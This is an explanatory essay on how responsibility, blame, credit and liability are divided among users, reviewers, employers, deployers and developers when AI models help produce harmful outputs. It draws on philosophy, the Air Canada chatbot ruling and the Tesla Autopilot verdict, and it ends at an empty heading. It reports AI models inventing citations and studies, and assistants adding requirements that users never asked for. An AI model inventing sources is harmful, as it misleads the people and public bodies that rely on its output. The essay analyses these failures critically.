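# Dividing responsibility between people and AI models for work they produce together

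## What people and models each contribute, and what responsibility means

People now write reports, computer programs and court filings with AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce new text in reply to written instructions, called prompts. A joint output is a text, program, decision or other product that both a person and a model shaped. Joint outputs contain mistakes, and some of them cause harm. When that happens, somebody has to work out who contributed what, whether anyone really checked the result, and who should answer for the harm.

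Such cases have already reached governments. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a healthcare report that the consultancy Deloitte produced for a Canadian province, which cited several fake studies and attached real researchers' names to them. By June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) had listed five cases of AI-generated text or citations slipping into official or quasi-official documents.

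Editors, managers, investigators and courts follow roughly the same steps in a case like this. They choose a standard, secure the record, measure the contributions, examine how the work was reviewed, and reach a finding. Before they start, they need to draw some distinctions, because everyday words like "author" and "responsible" have several meanings.

### What the person does

Steering means setting the model's goals, constraints and context through instructions. It includes the first request, any documents the person pastes in, and every later instruction, such as "shorter" or "more formal". Curation means choosing among the model's outputs. Asking for four drafts and keeping one is curation, and so is accepting the only draft, since the person could have rejected it. Editing means changing the output by hand. Approval means deciding to sign, send, publish or act on the result. One person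 may do all four, or an office may divide them, with a junior employee steering and editing and a manager approving.

Effort is a poor measure of how much a contribution matters. For example, deleting one false sentence can matter more than polishing thirty paragraphs. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, defines creative contribution as the ideas, decisions and judgments that shape a work, and warns against inferring it from the amount of activity.

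Cao (2026) applies a similar idea to authorship in *What Makes Creation Human?*, arguing that it depends on whether the person's own judgment and reasons shaped the work as it developed. Someone can enter many prompts, regenerate repeatedly and make the final pick without ever going beyond the options that the system's defaults made easy, while someone who delegates nearly all the execution can still determine the theme, the structure and the criteria for what stays in. This seems a reasonable test for authorship, but it would be a bad test for blame, because a person who approves a draft for no reason has a weak claim to be its author but still bears considerable responsibility for it.

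### What the model does

The model mostly does the execution, which means turning instructions into sentences or code. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They estimated that the models did 96–99% of the execution, while the people did 75–89% of the goal-shaping, which means proposing and refining what the output should be.

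The models' share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific, so the split between deciding and carrying out was less clear than those figures suggest. Models rarely set the overall aim, but they added technical constraints and correctness checks that users seldom specified themselves. After looking through an analysis of the session, one participant in a small follow-up study agreed with the final output but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

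Vague instructions leave more for the model to fill in. Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which models played both the user and the assistant. When they encouraged the simulated user to give only loose hints, the share of concrete requirements that came from the assistant rose from 31% to 70%. In one example, the simulated user said that a couple of navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant then required, among other things, that the section be a single flowing narrative without subheadings, although the user had not asked for this.

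*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) calls a collaboration model-led when the model generates the core ideas and the person mainly edits or reviews. In human-led collaboration, the person drives the thinking and the model helps with analogies, information and elaboration. A long session can presumably drift from one to the other without anyone deciding to switch.

### Why the finished text does not show the division

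Kim and colleagues describe two students. One develops an essay over twenty turns of conversation with a model and types every word, but the model proposes the central thesis and restructures key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint across a hundred turns and uses the model only as a typist. An instructor who has only the two essays cannot tell which process produced which. A detector that looks for machine-written wording would mislead the instructor, because it would clear the student who took the thesis from the model and flag the student who did the thinking.

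Asking the students might not settle it either. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with short ideas for assorted problems and wrote a sentence about each idea, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later they tried to recall where each idea and sentence had come from. When the idea came from the AI and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. A drop of that size would take someone who is right 19 times in 20 down to being right about half the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. Keyword ideas for stock problems are easier to forget than an essay someone has worked hard on, so the effect may be smaller in real work. But the student who borrowed a thesis from an AI and typed every word themselves is in the same position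 as participants in the condition with the worst recall, and could deny the borrowing in good faith.

*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes the workplace version. A worker who has prompted a model, then reviewed and accepted the resulting document, owns it procedurally, but their claim to authorship would not hold up under close questioning. The paper is a workshop proposal with no new data, but its description will be familiar to anyone who has asked a colleague to defend a paragraph the colleague had plainly never thought about.

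### Contribution, responsibility, liability and credit

Even if an inquiry established exactly who did what, this would not settle who is responsible. It would show each party's causal contribution, which is the difference that party's action made to the output or the harm, whether or not the party is to blame. A party is responsible if others may fairly ask it to explain the outcome, correct it or bear blame for it. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Credit is the praise a party deserves for what went well.

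A traffic accident shows how all four can differ. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, describes a driver who steers into a parked car because there is no other way to avoid a small boy who has run into the road. The boy and the driver both causally contributed to the damage. The driver is responsible at least to the extent of owing the car's owner an explanation, but he has a good one, which removes the blame. He also deserves some credit because the boy survived. If we add to the example that he works for a courier firm, in a place where the law makes such firms pay for any damage their vans do, then the firm is liable for the repairs even though it was nowhere near the scene.

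The paper divides responsibility into two stages. A person first has to answer for what happened, and is to blame only if the answer is inadequate. The paper calls the second stage "liability", meaning being open to blame or conviction, not having to compensate anyone. If a report that an employee wrote with a model contains a false citation, the employee has to explain it straight away, before anyone knows whether they did anything wrong, and refusing to do so would itself deserve criticism.

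Credit and blame have different requirements. According to *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), traditional theories allow blame for mere negligence, but deserving credit takes some effort or talent. A person can therefore do too little to earn praise for a good report and still be careless enough to deserve blame for a bad one. Deserving credit also doesn't guarantee visible recognition, which He, Houde and Weisz (2025) call "attribution" in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* Ghostwriters, for example, agree to go without it.

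People who agree about the contributions can still disagree about what follows from them. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to read logs of other students' work with a model and decide what to do about the grades. The two saw broadly the same pattern of AI use, but for one student, one teaching assistant gave a score of 0 and the other kept the original 100. Two graders are only an anecdote, but more logging would not have resolved this disagreement, because they applied different standards for what a student may hand over to a model.

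### The parties who may have to answer

Behind most joint outputs stand five parties, each of which made choices that someone can ask about:

- The **user** steers the model, curates its outputs and usually edits them.
- The **reviewer** approves the result, and may be the same person as the user. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
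- The **employer** sets the deadlines, the workload and the rules on using AI, and so largely determines how long a review can take.
- The **deployer** puts the model to use in a product or workplace. It picks the model, writes any standing instructions and decides whether, for instance, software checks that cited works exist.
- The **developer** builds the model. It chooses the training data and objectives, runs the tests and tells customers (or doesn't) about known faults.

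One organisation can hold several of these positions at once. For example, a company is developer, deployer and employer if it builds a model, offers it as a chatbot and has its staff write with it.

When this many parties contribute to a harm, it is hard to determine who is responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. Many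 of those involved could have acted differently, however, so the entry does not conclude that nobody was responsible. Some philosophers go further and argue that complex systems can create a responsibility gap, in which no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats an AI output as a composite of layers of human intentions, and proposes tracing the chain of design decisions and assessing each actor at its own layer. This seems like the right way to find the people to question. It works less well for errors that nobody intended, such as most made-up studies, because responsibility for those depends on what each party should have foreseen and prevented, and knowing what a party intended does little to establish that.

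The model is one of the causes of the output, which would have been different, or would not have existed, without the model's draft. Whether the model is also responsible is disputed, and *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reviews the arguments. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a computer could be morally responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires. John Sullins would count a robot as a full moral agent if it could carry out a nurse's duties autonomously and understood its role in the health system. Critics answer that punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer, or that a machine does not understand the meaning of the information it processes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took a position in between. They held that artificial agents, much like dogs, are accountable without being responsible. People correct a dog that damages property,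 and they can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Deborah Johnson objected that treating machines as agents in their own right draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

The 2023 revision of the entry reported that most philosophers would not hold existing computers morally responsible. Models have since become far more capable, which may strengthen Dennett's side of the argument, but greater capability does not answer the point about punishment. A model also owns no property, so a person or an organisation will have to pay any compensation for harm.

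### An invented case: the rent-subsidy report

In a hypothetical case, a city analyst asks a model for a report on the city's rent subsidies and tells it to "make the case stronger". The analyst picks one of four drafts, edits about a tenth of the words and sends the result to a manager, who approves it in six minutes. The report argues against the subsidies and cites a study that does not exist. The council cuts the programme, and tenants lose their subsidies.

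The analyst steered, curated and edited, and the manager approved. The city is the employer. It is also the deployer if it set the model up for its staff, but if the analyst used a vendor's writing tool, the vendor is at least partly the deployer. The developer is the company that built the model.

Several of these facts are less informative than they seem. The analyst's request to "make the case stronger" could have meant finding better evidence or using firmer wording, so the model had to interpret it, but it was not a request to invent anything. Editing a tenth of the words could mean rewriting the conclusions or just correcting punctuation. Six minutes is short for a long report, but it is enough time to look up one citation, if the manager thought to.

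It is also unknown whether the false citation was in all four drafts or only in the one the analyst chose. Choosing another draft would have kept it out only in the second case. The analyst may even have introduced it while editing. The council may also have been ready to cut the programme regardless of what the report contained. If so, someone must still answer for the false study, but it did not cause the tenants to lose their subsidy.

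## On what grounds someone can be held responsible

Before collecting evidence, an investigator has to decide what would make someone responsible, because that determines which facts matter. If signing a document makes a person responsible for everything in it, the signature is nearly all the evidence the investigator needs. If people are responsible only for what they could control, the investigator also has to find out how many documents the signer had to approve that day, what they knew about the model's faults, and whether they had the authority to send a draft back. Many of the proposed standards are replies to a 2004 argument about machines that learn.

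### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Traditionally, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control, meaning that they could choose freely among suitable alternatives, and knew the relevant facts. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how these conditions usually divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual in effect transfers control to the operator by telling them what to expect. The same applies when the manual is unwritten, as with a candle. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

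Occasionally nobody has enough control. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost. He then argued that machine learning would make such cases common:

1. Nobody can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour without enough control over it.
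2. The author of a conventional program writes every line and can inspect and correct it. The designer of a neural network cannot, because what the network has learned sits in a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly. The designer can only test it and watch what it does.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use also picks up behaviour from its surroundings. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even if the designer did everything right.
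4. The operator often cannot make up for this, because the machine has information that the operator lacks, or works too fast for anyone to supervise.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If this is right, there is a growing class of harms for which nobody had enough control to be responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

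The second step fits language models well. The third fits less well, since a model's parameters usually stay fixed during use, although its replies depend on the conversation so far. The fourth step is the weakest for joint outputs. Matthias considered having a human expert verify each result, but he called this the trivial solution and set it aside. His example was a lung-cancer detector for rural areas with no pathologist to check the results. A report that passes through an analyst and a manager has two people who could check it, and either could look up a citation.

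Matthias also dismissed statistical knowledge, which seems too hasty. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But a driver with worn brakes is to blame for setting off, even though they cannot predict when the brakes will fail. Similarly, anyone who knows that models sometimes invent studies has a reason to check, even though nobody can predict which study a model will invent.

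In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew a more drastic conclusion from a similar argument. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong targets, and blaming them for what a learning machine chooses would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, as an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target. But holding the officer responsible becomes less fair the more the machine chooses for itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to answer for what they do. Since he held that a just war requires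 someone to answer for each death, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argued that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the machine is not an agent, its behaviour traces back to the people who set it up.

Sparrow's most relevant example for joint outputs is a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire by looking at a display on which an AI has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on information that may be wrong. A manager who approves a report drafted with an AI model also depends on what the model supplied, but usually has more time and can check other sources.

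*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. The culpability gap is Matthias's problem, in which nobody is fairly to blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why they acted as they did. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision. An active responsibility gap occurs before any harm, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or are not equipped to fulfil it. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a city that sacks a manager over a bad report has found someone to blame, but residents may still not know why the council decided as it did.

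### Whoever signs answers for everything

The quickest way to close the culpability gap is to name the person responsible in advance. Everyone then knows whom to ask, nobody has to reconstruct a long conversation with a model, and that person has a strong reason to read the work before signing it.

In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) analyse responsibility using the sociologist Erving Goffman's division of the speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position they express and who answers for them. When a politician delivers a speechwriter's text, the politician is animator and principal, and the speechwriter is the author. Because "author" in ordinary English also covers the principal, O'Driscoll and McGreal rename Goffman's author the "designer".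 They argue that in an AI-assisted article, the model can share the designer's role with the person, but the principal has to be human. They used DeepSeek V-3.2 on their own article and accepted full responsibility for the content.

A text can have more than one principal. In 2025 the BBC, on legal advice, cut a phrase about a president's corruption from its broadcast of a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that this edit made the BBC a principal of the broadcast version. They would hold an author responsible for the truth and originality of the claims, and a publisher for the soundness of its review process. They would not hold publishers responsible for every idea they print, because publishers would then avoid controversial ones. An employer and its staff could divide responsibility in much the same way.

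Separating content from wording is difficult because models contribute to both. O'Driscoll and McGreal admit that their scheme is a simplification, since people often find out what they want to say by writing it. In Kim and colleagues' logs, models also added requirements that users had not specified. If a model that was supposed to help with the form makes up a study, it adds to the content, and the human principal then answers for a claim they never had in mind. This may be fair if they had a proper chance to read and check it, but a signature is poor evidence that they did.

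### Nobody answers for what they could not control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where the person nearest to an automated system is blamed despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, which made the accident far worse, and the newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor. Elish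 accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but she objects that they took the blame while the people who had designed the control room and run the plant largely escaped it.

Assigning responsibility according to real control spares people who could not have prevented the harm and directs attention to those who could prevent the next one. But it can also make ignorance an excuse. A manager who never learns how models fail and never opens the attachments knows less than a diligent colleague, and so would be less to blame under a crude version of this standard. The standard therefore has to cover what a person should have known and done, and who was responsible for any ignorance.

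Elish's main cases also involve systems running in real time, where operators had to act on bad information in an emergency. A report can usually wait, so anyone who claims that its reviewer was a moral crumple zone needs some evidence, such as an impossible workload or a boss who punished delays. Waiting before naming a culprit also helps. Elish thinks crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. In the Therac-25 case, blame did reach the manufacturer, but investigators had already spent months looking into the causes when the accidents became public.

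### Each party answers for its share of the cause

Another approach is to divide responsibility according to how much each party contributed. This is attractive because it treats a large contribution differently from a trivial one.

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, provide a detailed way of doing this for credit. They argue that "who is the creator?" is a misleading question, because a collective creates the output. The collective can include the user, the developer, the people whose work went into the training data, and the model itself. A member's claim to credit depends on several features:

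- **Relevance and non-redundancy.** How different would the output have been without this contribution, and could someone else easily have supplied it?
- **Control.** How precisely and reliably could the contributor steer the output? A user who types "cat on a mat" and accepts whatever appears has little control. One who keeps refining the prompt has more, and someone who gets the right image first time can still have control if they would have corrected a wrong one.
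- **Originality.** Was the contribution new and particular to this contributor?

Developers rarely help make any particular output, so Khosrowi and colleagues do not usually count them among its creators. But they hold developers responsible for a system's general tendencies, which would presumably include a tendency to invent sources.

These tests suit credit better than blame, because a reviewer can deserve blame without having written any of the text. They also don't settle who is responsible for the model's share. If an inquiry found that the model had contributed 70% of a false passage, it would still have to decide which person or organisation is responsible for that 70%.

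How much each person contributed to an outcome also depends on which theory of causation one prefers. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet would have been enough to kill, and in the other it took both. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, the assassins contribute more when both bullets are necessary. If it means transferring energy to the victim, they contribute more when either bullet would have been enough. Kiener agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that one person's responsibility does not shrink merely because others share it. So if an analyst and a manager could each have caught a false citation, neither is less responsible merely because the other could have caught it too.

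### Those who design and profit answer

Responsibility could also move to the companies that build and deploy models. A developer can reduce an error across millions of outputs at once, while a user can only correct the output they are working on. It also seems fair that a company that earns money from a product should bear some of its risks. Matthias has moved in this direction. His *From coder to creator* (2009) proposed criteria for treating machines as responsible in a purely legal sense, but in 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

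*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) develops this into a legal proposal. It mainly covers AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as searching the web in many steps and writing up the findings. These systems choose their steps partly at random, respond to the whole history of the exchange, and adapt to the user's preferences. If a scholar keeps asking about comparative constitutional law, the system may start adding foreign cases unprompted, and it may be unclear whether the idea was the scholar's or the system's. Mukherjee and Chang call such contributions "unmappable", meaning that in practice nobody can reliably attribute them to either the user or the system.

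They argue that this undermines both usual grounds for liability, because the user did not control the particular result and the developer could not foresee it. It also creates what they call an enterprise responsibility gap, in which a company profits from an AI system but escapes liability because nobody can show whether the fault came from the training data, the company's settings or the system's later adaptation.

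Mukherjee and Chang propose "functional equivalence". If reasonable record-keeping has failed to establish who contributed what, the law should treat the human and AI contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibilities. They present this as a practical default and do not claim that people and machines are morally equal. In copyright, the person who organised the work would normally own it, provided that they kept records and certified a final human review. Liability for harm would depend on who was best placed to manage the risk beforehand, rather than on tracing the cause. In high-risk fields, developers could be liable without proof of fault, and the organisations that deploy their systems could face wider liability. A "safe harbour" would reduce liability for organisations that could demonstrate proper testing, monitoring and oversight. For widespread smaller harms,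 they suggest compensation funds like the American one for vaccine injuries.

Assigning liability to whoever could best manage the risk is a promising way to compensate victims, but it hardly depends on whether the human and AI contributions count as equal. The claim that contributions are unmappable is also too broad. It may be impossible to say who first thought of a report's overall argument, but a saved draft can show whether a false citation was already in the model's text. Mukherjee and Chang call for statistical research to estimate the human and AI shares, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the problem is fundamental. If developers and employers paid all the compensation, users would also have less reason to check the work.

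### Perhaps there is no gap, or a welcome one

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a problem. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be so bad. These are reasonable challenges, particularly for joint outputs, where a person nearly always had some chance to intervene. But if the practice is flexible, people can also adapt it by blaming whoever is easiest to blame, which is how moral crumple zones form.

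Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare people some of that burden. The appeal is easy to see for a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator. It is much weaker when a public body owes the people affected an explanation, even if the choice is tragic, as one between tenants and taxpayers may be. Nor does the argument excuse carelessness, such as failing to look up a citation, which involves no tragic choice.

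In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that the dispute over such gaps largely corresponds to older disputes about responsibility, especially about the significance of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If so, learning more about how AI works is unlikely to settle it.

### Answering without fault

Contrary to the gap argument, Kiener thinks that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible, because a person may have to answer for harm without being at fault. In his view, it is enough that the person caused or contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

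Kiener's central example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver took every reasonable precaution, so he is not to blame. But if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. He owes them an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it, and some assurance that he had taken care. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason someone fails to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

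When AI causes harm, engineers, testers, regulators and users can all have a duty to answer for it. A small contribution may weaken that duty but does not remove it. This seems right for the duty to explain, which gives an investigator good grounds to question everyone involved without accusing any of them. But that duty does not determine whom to blame or who should pay, and if a dozen parties all owe the victims an explanation, each may wait for someone else to begin.

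### Unowned judgment

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper for the workshop that Imteyaz and colleagues proposed, is about whether anyone can stand behind what the work claims. Ye calls a judgment "unowned" if AI helped shape it and it enters consequential work without a person or institution prepared to answer for it.

Ye's main example is peer review. One reviewer forms an opinion and uses a model to polish the wording. Another submits a model's objections without being able to evaluate or defend them. A rule about disclosing AI use would treat both reviewers alike, although only the second has failed to do the job. A criticism written by a model can still be acceptable if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. Where a judgment came from therefore matters less than whether someone has adopted it, and a log of the conversation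 cannot show whether they have.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution would choose the most important decisions, and for each one a person would have to be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Nobody would have to record every prompt. For a peer reviewer, these decisions might include the paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. For a journalist, they might include the factual framing and the interpretation of sources.

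Ye also wants workers to be able to disclose AI use without automatically losing credit. Journalists in Chinese newsrooms told interviewers they were reluctant to discuss their AI use with colleagues, who might think them lazy. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which people hide their own methods and see only each other's finished work.

Checkpoints would help most with the active responsibility gap, because they assign duties before anything goes wrong. They would be less reliable afterwards, because an employee who never thought about a paragraph can ask a model for a defence of it and learn that defence before the interview. A checkpoint can also become a formality, and Ye's examples illustrate the idea without testing whether it works. Asking someone to explain a judgment is still worthwhile, but an answer given on the day of approval is much better evidence than one given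 after a scandal.

### The verdicts on the rent-subsidy report

In the invented case, the standards point to different people and call for different evidence.

| Standard | Who answers for the false study | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The manager, and the analyst if the report names them as its author | The approval record |
| Control and knowledge | The analyst, the manager or the city, depending on who could really have caught it | Workloads, deadlines, training, warnings about the model |
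| Causal contribution | Everyone who made a difference, with the model's share left over | The four drafts, the prompts, the edits |
| Design and profit | The developer and the deployer | Test results, contracts, any citation-checking tool |
| Functional equivalence | If the records cannot settle who contributed what, whoever could best have managed the risk | The surviving records, proof of testing and oversight |
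| Answering without fault | The analyst, the manager, the city and probably the developer | Each party's duties |
| Owned judgment | Whoever adopted the claim, or the city if it assigned the judgment to nobody | Notes made at the time, interviews |

The manager's responsibility varies most. If the city gave the manager sixty documents to approve that day, the manager is just as responsible under the signature standard, but under the control standard much of the blame moves to the city. If the manager had a free afternoon and chose to spend six minutes on the report, the manager is responsible under both standards.

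The developer's responsibility depends partly on how the analyst worked. Mukherjee and Chang treat ordinary prompting and choosing among outputs as using a tool, for which the user is normally liable. An analyst who wrote a prompt, picked one of four drafts and edited it fits that description fairly well. Their argument for functional equivalence would be much stronger if the analyst had handed the whole project to a system that searched, adapted and wrote for several days.

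No single standard works well for explanation, blame and compensation, because they are different things. Kiener's broad test seems best for deciding who owes an explanation, control and knowledge for deciding whom to blame, and the ability to manage the risk for deciding who should pay where the law leaves that open. On this approach, the analyst, the manager and the city would all have to explain themselves to the tenants immediately. The analyst would probably deserve some blame for passing on a citation without looking it up, unless the city had said that its software checked citations. Whether the manager also deserved blame would depend on what else they had to approve that day.

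## Who answers under the law and professional rules

Courts and professional bodies cannot wait for agreement on which standard is right, and in practice they mix them. A lawyer who signs a brief is answerable for it, but the penalty depends heavily on what the lawyer did before and after signing. A manufacturer can owe compensation without being at fault. A person can be responsible for a whole text even if they hold copyright in only a few sentences of it.

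### The model is not a defendant

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

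In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for information from its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

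The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The decision therefore does not make companies automatically liable for every chatbot error. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether careful testing would have been a defence. It did decide that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another, but professionals who rely on a model get much less leniency.

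California has a similar principle in statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, which seems right, since it removes a defence without creating any new duty.

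An employer in California therefore cannot avoid liability by saying that the model invented the study. But a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen a particular use, or that the user skipped an obvious check. AB 316 blocks only the crudest version of Matthias's responsibility gap, because his argument is about control and foresight.

### Benavides v. Tesla: from percentages to dollars

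Comparative fault means dividing the blame for a harm into percentages. The best-known recent example involving an automated system is a car crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, which left Tesla as the only defendant at trial.

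Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, that Tesla should have restricted the system to the roads it was designed for, and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom had already ruled that McGee's admitted bad driving did not automatically make him solely responsible. She pointed to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). A reviewer who did not check the citations because a vendor had advertised automatic citation checks could make a similar argument.

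In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. It put McGee's share at 67% and Tesla's at 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the sums behind the headline figure:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
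| McGee's 67%, which Tesla did not have to pay | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant, not to compensate anyone. To award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Because only Tesla owed them, it had to pay about 74% of all the money awarded, even though it had 33% of the fault.

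The percentages are less precise than they look. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, notes that the plaintiffs took only strict-liability claims to trial, which require a defective product but no carelessness. The jury was therefore weighing one man's negligence against a flaw in a car, and the two have no common unit. If the crash needed both the distraction and the defect, removing either would have prevented it, so no measurement of causes could have produced 67 and 33. The numbers are better read as the jury's judgment of each party's fair share of the damages.

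Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

One issue in the appeal is whether to apply the fault percentages before or after calculating the limit on punitive damages. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the $200 million award would stand, but three times Tesla's share is only $127.71 million. Bloom used the full amount. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that, under that approach, a defendant with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3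 million in punitive damages. It also cites a 2023 case in which Florida's Supreme Court used the reduced figure. The Chamber seems right on this point, because punishing Tesla on the basis of McGee's share is hard to reconcile with dividing the fault at all.

The Chamber also argues that Tesla should not have lost, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. That is a strong point about the technology, but it does not refute the complaint about the name or about what drivers came to expect.

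The outcome also depends on who was injured. Marquette Law School points out that if McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing under the same division of fault in most American states, because they bar claimants who bear most of the fault.

### Compensation without fault in Europe

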